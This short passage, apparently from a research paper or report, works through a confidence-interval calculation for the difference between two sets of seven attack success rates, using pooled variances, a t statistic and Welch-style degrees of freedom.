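A reader can recalculate the result from the 14 ASRs and ω². The variances of the two lists are 11.17 and 10.58 squared points, and their sum divided by 7 is 3.11. The case term is 0.050/200, or 2.5 squared points. The total is 5.61, so the standard error is √5.61 = 2.37 points and the t statistic is 9.0/2.37 = 3.8. The degrees of freedom are 12 × (5.61/3.11)² = 39, which gives a critical value of 2.02. The interval is therefore 9.0 ± 4.8 points.
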